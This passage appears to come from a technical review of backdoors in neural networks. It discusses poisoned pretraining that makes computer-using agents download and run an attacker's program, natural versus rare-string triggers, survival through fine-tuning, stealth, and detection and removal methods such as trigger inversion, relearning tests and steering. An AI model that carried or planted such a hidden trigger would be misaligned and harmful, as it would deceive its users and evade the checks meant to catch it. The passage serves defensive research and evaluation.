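Before any backdoor was planted, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of the 300 problems, or 33.7%. Planting the ordinary backdoor reduced this to 20 problems, and the developer's training did not repair the damage. The final agents solved 4.7% with the ordinary backdoor and 5.3% with the prepared one. The paper describes the prepared backdoors as maintaining comparable task performance, but it compares them with a model that the ordinary backdoor had already damaged. A buyer who compared the supplied model with the original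 would have noticed that it solved about 80% fewer problems.

An attacker who had to preserve the model's ability might have ended up with a weaker backdoor, or might have found a way to keep both the ability and a strong backdoor. The results for the largest model don't show which would have happened. They are better evidence of how training affects an existing backdoor than of whether a capable agent could carry one unnoticed.

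### From web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues, also in October 2026, tested a longer sequence of training stages. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model to operate a computer through typed commands, using clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

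The experiments used two types of trigger. One was a string of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on some users' computers, so the user's own request could contain it. The table shows the ASR after all the training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
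|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Natural | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |

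The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, and the rate for a single attempt is 50.9%. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% for a single attempt. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, 32 independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. On those prompts, the command appeared in roughly one attempt in six.

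The researchers tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents, and the table gives the results for the more successful one. With the other, the highest average after all the training was 3.2%, even with 32 attempts.

Most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, as it did for Zhan and colleagues, but here the ASR rose. For the natural trigger in the largest model, the 32-attempt ASR rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, then stayed at 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string, it was 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same four stages. Fine-tuning taught these models the chat format, which probably explains the rise in most runs, but one of the three largest models already had an ASR of 85.0% with the natural trigger before it had learned the format.

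The two studies are compatible. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that could already follow instructions, so fine-tuning could only preserve or damage it. Hu and colleagues' models had an association in their weights but mostly could not act on it until fine-tuning supplied the missing skill. A rise in ASR during fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily mean that the association grew stronger, although a fall does mean that the backdoor weakened.

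### Controls and false triggers

Hu and colleagues trained one clean model of each size and tested it on all the triggered prompts. None of these models produced the attacker's command, so the poisoned text must have caused the behaviour in the poisoned models.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models had an FTR of 0.0% on 300 ordinary requests for commands at every stage after pretraining. The earlier figure of at most 0.06% per attempt comes from the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed or replaced by a neutral identifier. With 32 attempts per prompt, up to 1.0% of these prompts produced at least one false trigger. That is far below the 10.5% for the largest model but closer to the 2.1% for the smallest.

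The poisoned models also looked normal in ordinary tests. After pretraining, the largest ones averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all training stages, they started their answers with the right command 67.2% of the time, versus 64.6% for the clean model. This backdoor was much stealthier than the one Zhan and colleagues planted in their largest model. But these agents were also weak, and both poisoned and clean ones produced the exact command expected only about 12% of the time.

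### Why the natural trigger did better

The natural trigger's single-attempt ASR was 28 times as high as the rare string's in the largest model. This may be partly because the model had learned the meaning of the natural trigger's ordinary words from clean text, while the rare symbols had few associations that the backdoor could use. The natural trigger was also a family of paths, which may have led the model to learn a general rule. After fine-tuning, paths absent from the poisoned text worked about as well as those in it, with 32-attempt ASRs of 92.0% and 92.2%. The generalisation gap, as *Lilith* measures it for images, was therefore almost zero.

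The experiment can't confirm either explanation, because the two triggers appeared in different kinds of request. Hu and colleagues put the natural trigger into requests to set something up on a computer, where downloading and running a program is fairly normal. They put the rare string into unrelated tasks, such as finding files or checking logs, and screened out requests to download or install anything. The attacker's command was therefore much closer to a reasonable answer with the natural trigger than with the rare string.

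The paper also does not report how often the poisoned models produced the command in response to the setup requests *without* the natural trigger. The clean models never produced it, so the poison was responsible for the 92.7%. But the poison may have taught the models to use the attacker's command for setup requests in general, with the file path adding only part of the effect. Some of the 92.7% would then be false triggers. The 0.0% FTR on ordinary requests doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how the models respond to setup requests.

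Two further tests would help separate the explanations. One would give the models the same setup requests with neutral file paths, and the other would put the rare string into those requests. So far, the results show that a backdoor with a natural trigger can survive an agent's training, but not that natural triggers survive better than rare ones.

A natural trigger gives the attacker access to machines they could never have reached with a planted string, but they cannot choose when the behaviour appears. Anyone whose computer has such paths could activate the backdoor by accident, and the first victim to notice might expose it.

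### Does survival increase with model size?

In the main experiment, the average ASR after training rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, and they expect the problem to be at least as severe in frontier models, which are far larger. They call how survival scales the most consequential question their work leaves open.

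The trend for the natural trigger is steep, but it is based on only three model sizes, all small, and individual runs vary widely. The best run with 1.7 billion parameters came close to the worst run with 4 billion. For the rare string, the range for the middle size overlaps with the ranges for the other two.

The paper's additional experiments, which gave each model an amount of clean text suited to its size, complicate the trend further. The next table compares three runs that each used the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents.

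| Model size (parameters) | Pretraining tokens | Poisoned share | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Here the mid-sized model was by far the most vulnerable. Its attack success rate was higher than in any of the three main runs at that size, even though those runs used about ten times as many poisoned documents. The peak may be due to chance, since each row is a single run, but the smooth trend in the main experiment is also based on few runs, only three per size.

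The results at low poisoning rates also limit how far the finding of Souly and colleagues extends. Although 250 documents reliably teach a model to produce gibberish, they were not enough for a specific command to survive three further stages. Hu and colleagues found an ASR of zero after the agent's training in all five runs with 250 documents. The largest model produced the command on 1.4% of rare-string prompts with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000, a difference that Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

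Other studies disagree about whether backdoors persist better in larger models. According to Souly and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* found that they were more likely to do so. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that persistence clearly increased with size only for the backdoor that repeats the prompt. In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter agent kept more of its backdoor than either the smaller agent or the 30-billion-parameter one, but the largest model also belongs to a newer family with a different design. Li, Liu and colleagues compared several attacks in their survey of fine-tuning security and found their effectiveness to be "highly model-dependent and non-monotonic with scale".

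The trend reported by Hu and colleagues comes from three small models, so extending it to frontier models is a guess, and it can't provide a figure for a model a hundred times larger. Developers can still reasonably take the possibility seriously, because nothing in these studies suggests that size protects a model, and testing it directly would require very expensive training runs.

### What the later training is about

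The content of later training may matter as much as its length. Li, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Backdoor4Good* (2026) with harmless conditional behaviours, which work like backdoors but serve the model's owner. A trigger in the system prompt (the instructions an operator gives a model before the user's message) made the model refuse harmful requests, adopt a certain style, identify its maker or give otherwise restricted answers. Across four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the triggers worked 97% of the time on average, and the behaviours appeared less than 2% of the time without them.

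Li, Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on either general instructions or programming data. The behaviours mostly survived the general instructions, but the programming data weakened some of them. In certain models, the safety behaviour was the most fragile. Weakened behaviours usually stopped responding to their triggers rather than appearing at the wrong times.

They describe the general instructions as similar to the original training and the programming data as a larger change, and conclude that a larger change does more damage. P-Trojan showed the same pattern when it weakened during training on maths and programming. But with only one dataset of each kind, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the distance from the original training or some other property of the programming data.

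In Zhan and colleagues' work on coding agents, the developer's data came from the same kind of work as the attacker's, yet it removed most of the ordinary backdoors, so similar data doesn't always preserve a backdoor. One difference is that this data trained the agents to choose the right command in the situations where the attacker wanted a different one. General instructions would have had much less to do with a trigger in the system prompt. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the behaviours they studied also became less durable when the later data contained strong or competing system prompts. Clean training may therefore weaken a backdoor most when it covers the part of the input that holds the trigger and teaches a competing response there, even if it never includes the trigger itself. None of these studies varied that overlap on its own, so this remains a hypothesis.

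## What the trade-offs mean for detection and removal

Ordinary training removes a backdoor only by accident, and often incompletely. A defender who suspects one has to search for it or train against it deliberately, and some of the properties attackers want make this easier. An effective trigger has a strong, regular effect that a computer can search for. If altered triggers also work, the defender doesn't have to find the original. If the backdoor works across datasets, the defender can search with whatever inputs are available. Stability mostly favours the attacker, because removing a backdoor tied to the model's ordinary abilities may damage them.

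### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for a small input change that flips many of a model's predictions to the same label. The defender needs the model and usually a few clean inputs, but not the trigger. For images, the search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $M$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. For a suspected target label $y_t$, it solves

$$\min_{M,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-M)\,x+M\Delta),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\|M\|_1$$

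The first term favours patterns that produce the label, and the second favours small patches. The combined objective resembles the attacker's, except that the weights stay fixed and only the trigger varies.

The defender repeats the search for every label and looks for one that is unusually easy to reach. In a backdoored traffic sign classifier, for example, a patch might need 300 pixels to make the model classify most signs as "stop" but only 12 to make it classify them as "speed limit". Comparing labels matters because adversarial patches can fool clean models too.

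Inversion had won nine of the 11 rounds of TrojAI, a competition to detect backdoored models, when Zhu, Tang and colleagues studied it in *Gradient Shaping* (2024). To find out why it worked so well, they measured how much noise a trigger could tolerate before the prediction changed, which they call the trigger effective radius. They compared this radius with the AUC of Neural Cleanse, an inversion detector, for ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Backdoors with a larger radius were generally easier to detect, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC ($r^2=0.60$).

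The likely reason is that the search follows gradients. If many approximate versions of the trigger also activate the backdoor, the search can start far from the trigger and still find a gradient that leads towards it. The ten attacks differed in other ways too, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of the radius. Zhu, Tang and colleagues also found that a backdoor can be effective with a small radius, so a failed search does not prove that a model is clean. This finding also counts against the claim in *CLIP-Inspector* that evading such a search inevitably harms the attack.

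*DISTIL* (2025) searches for a backdoor trigger without clean images. It uses the suspect classifier to guide a pretrained image generator, and adds noise during the search to discourage patterns that fool the classifier but are not the planted trigger.

### Searching language models

In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested similar searches on language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data. They argue that a defender must know the behaviour because every language model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish on request.

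A gradient-based search found jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, but it never recovered the planted trigger. A variant that also used the model's internal representation of refusal found more effective jailbreaks but also never recovered the trigger. A vocabulary scan that added curvature information recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Trying thousands of candidate strings gave mixed results. The planted trigger usually had a high attack success rate (ASR), but so did many other strings, and in one model the trigger ranked only around the middle. Poisoning had made these models easier to jailbreak in general, which can alert a defender that something is wrong but also makes the trigger harder to pick out. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to be the full paper on this benchmark, concludes that some techniques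 can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

Backdoors trained on one set of harmful prompts also worked on three other sets, so defenders can test for such backdoors without the attacker's prompts.

A scan of words would probably miss a trigger that is a situation, such as a particular year. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from the model's internals when they already knew the backdoored action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

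Defenders can avoid guessing the trigger by comparing a model with its original version. *Watch the Weights* (2025) derives directions from the difference in weights and monitors activity along them. This method reportedly stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks, with a false positive rate below 1.2%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Both methods require an original version that the defender can trust.

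### Other triggers after removal

Researchers often judge a removal method by whether the original trigger's ASR falls to chance. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues tested whether other triggers would still work. For each image, they searched for a faint change that produced the attacker's label and shifted the image's representation in the same direction as the original trigger.

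The table shows ASRs on CIFAR-10 after two defences. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to match a clean model's internal attention patterns.

| Backdoor | Original trigger, after BAN | Alternative triggers, after BAN | Original trigger, after NAD | Alternative triggers, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
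| Blend (a faint overlaid picture) | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware (a different trigger for each image) | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Most of the original triggers fell to about chance, so a test of the original trigger alone would have passed nearly all these models. The alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 87% of images. (The paper's introduction says over 90%, which is higher than any result for these two defences.)

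They also tested a defender who knows the original trigger and retrains the model on triggered images with the correct labels. This brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance for every backdoor except Input-Aware, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Retraining on alternative triggers instead did not help much. For BadNets, WaNet and Blend on CIFAR-10, those triggers still worked on more than 95% of images.

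The geometric picture from *Lilith* suggests that retraining can move images with the original trigger out of the region that the network assigns to the attacker's class, while other changes to an image can still move it into that region. A low ASR for the original trigger therefore shows only that this trigger has stopped working.

It is less clear how much of the alternative triggers' success depends on the backdoor. An attacker can fool a clean classifier by altering each image separately, and the paper does not report running the same search on its clean models, which received only the original triggers. It also defines the backdoor region as every representation that the classifier assigns to the attacker's label, including those of ordinary images from that class.

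Abad and colleagues also measured the direction of the shift, because a trigger can reach the attacker's label without using the backdoor. But the direction towards the attacker's class might be similar in a clean model. If, for example, the same search succeeded on 75% of images with a clean model that had also gone through BAN, most of the 80.9% for BadNets would reflect ordinary weakness to adversarial examples.

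The same problem affects Abad and colleagues' suggestion that detection is easier than researchers had assumed because a defender needs to find only one trigger that reaches the region. If a search also finds such triggers in clean models, finding one is not enough to identify a backdoor. A single new trigger that worked on many images would be better evidence, but they leave the search for one to future work.

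### Removal as forgetting

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) examines what training would have to do to remove a backdoor completely. It defines complete removal as making the model give the same outputs as one that never had the backdoor, on both ordinary and triggered inputs. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The defender wants the network to forget only the backdoor.

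Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $\theta_c$ the weights after learning the ordinary task, and $\theta_b$ the weights after also learning the backdoor. For a simplified network whose outputs change in proportion to its weights, Zhu, Wei and colleagues derive two conditions on the removal task's gradients $g_u$:

$$g_u\parallel(\theta_b-\theta_c),\qquad g_u\perp(\theta_c-\theta_0)$$

Under the first condition, removal should change the weights in the direction opposite to the backdoor's change. Under the second, it should change them at right angles to the change that taught the ordinary task. Both conditions can hold exactly only if the backdoor's change and the ordinary task's change are at right angles to each other. If they overlap, the backdoor and the ordinary task are entangled.

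When a backdoor is entangled with the ordinary task, removing it imprecisely can harm that task. Suppose a model has two weights and only the first affects the ordinary task. If the backdoor changed the weights by $(0,1)$ and a defender overshoots by half, subtracting $(0,1.5)$, the remaining error of $(0,-0.5)$ does not affect the ordinary task. If the backdoor's change was $(0.6,0.8)$, the same overshoot leaves an error of $(-0.3,-0.4)$, which harms the ordinary task because it alters the first weight.

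Exactly reversing the backdoor's changes would restore the clean model in both cases. The damage from removal therefore comes from entanglement together with imperfect knowledge of what the backdoor changed. Backdoors trained to align with ordinary learning, such as P-Trojan, may be especially hard to remove cleanly, although these experiments did not include it.

In practice, the defender has neither the trigger nor a clean model to copy. Zhu, Wei and colleagues' method searches for image changes that activate the backdoor while preserving the image's real content, then retrains the model on those images with the correct labels. Using 5% of the clean training data, it reduced the average attack success rate across eight attacks on a ResNet-18 network from 99.6% to 1.4%, compared with 10.0% for the next best defence.

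The paper attributes the loss of clean accuracy partly to entanglement, and identifies three of the attacks (Refool, SIG and Narcissus) as particularly entangled. The table below shows average losses, in percentage points, calculated from its results for these three attacks and for the other five. In the last row, the defender had real triggered images.

| Test | Three entangled attacks | Five other attacks |
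|---|---|---|
| New method, ResNet-18, first comparison | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| New method, ResNet-18, second comparison | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| New method, vision transformer | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Retraining with the real trigger, ResNet-18 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The first comparison fits the theory well, the second less well, and the vision transformer results hardly at all. The transformer's largest loss, 22 points, came from removing an attack that was not among the three entangled ones. When the defender had the real trigger, entanglement made no clear difference, which suggests that much of the loss comes from having to guess the trigger.

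### Backdoors that come back

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also tested how much of each backdoor remained by briefly retraining the cleaned models on data with a few poisoned examples. Models that had never been backdoored did not readily learn the backdoor this way, but many cleaned models quickly relearned it. Retraining raised the average attack success rate over ten attacks from 10.8% to 77.7% in models cleaned with a defence called SAU, and from 3.9% to 12.5% in models cleaned with the new method.

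Even retraining with real triggered images did not always remove the backdoor completely. For Refool, retraining reduced the ASR to 2.6%, but the relearning test brought it back to 70.8%. With the new method, the ASR was 1.4% before the relearning test and 11.6% after it. The relearning test gives better evidence of a remaining backdoor than the success of alternative triggers does, because it includes a comparison with clean models.

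Language models may have a related problem. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This knowledge was not a backdoor, but the finding is another reason to distrust a removal test that checks only whether a behaviour has stopped appearing.

### Steering a backdoored model

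Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Harabor, Ye and colleagues used it in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were motivated by the thousands of downloadable models that people have modified to stop refusing requests. The weights of these models differ from the originals for an openly stated reason, so a difference alone does not suggest a backdoor.

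Steering along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user would not know the trigger. No single change switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

This is evidence against only one way of building a direction without the trigger. A direction that helps detect a behaviour may not control it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), which trains the model instead of steering it, reports removing several types of backdoor from language models without knowing their triggers.

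Steering has worked better in some other experiments. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues report that steering made about 80% of backdoored responses safe in pairs of related models fine-tuned on identical backdoor data.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests don't always show when steering has made a model's written answers worse. A defence can therefore appear to preserve the model's abilities when it has made the model much less useful.

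### What a sound evaluation reports

A sound evaluation of an attack or a defence needs more than the ASR of the original trigger. It should report the following:

| Measurement | Reason |
|---|---|
| ASR at release and after each later stage of training or removal | Later training can weaken a backdoor, or reveal one that was almost invisible at first. |
| ASR for altered and newly found triggers | The original trigger may stop working while others still work. |
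| False triggers, including on near misses | A broad backdoor may go off by accident on inputs that ordinary test sets lack. |
| Success on single and repeated attempts, for each input | A low rate per attempt can still matter if an attacker can retry. |
| Clean performance by class or type of task, including written answers | Averages and multiple-choice tests can hide damage. |
| The same results for a clean model after the same training and removal | Some apparent successes would occur without a backdoor. |

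The number of test inputs and training runs also matters. If a cleaned model shows no sign of the backdoor on 100 triggered inputs, that is weak evidence of safety. A backdoor with a true success rate of 3% on every input would still produce this result with probability $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, yet it would work at least once in 32 independent attempts about 62% of the time.

How much a model appears to have changed can also depend on which general benchmark is used. In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, poisoned models had almost the same average accuracy on three benchmarks as cleanly fine-tuned models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the difference ranged from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of 10.

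How to interpret the other results often depends on the clean control. Here is a hypothetical evaluation of the sign reader with the yellow-sticker backdoor. Every row except the last gives the share of signs to which the network assigns the attacker's label.

| Test | Backdoored model | Same model after removal | Clean model after the same removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow sticker | 93% | 4% | 3% |
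| Orange sticker | 70% | 35% | 4% |
| Faint change computed for each image | 99% | 80% | 76% |
| No trigger | 3% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 86% | 87% |

The removal did not work, because the orange sticker still works on 35% of signs, against 4% for the clean model. A test with only the yellow sticker would have missed this. The 80% in the third row is weak evidence of a backdoor, since the same procedure fools the clean model almost as often. The clean model's accuracy ended up only one point higher, so most of the lost accuracy came from the removal method.
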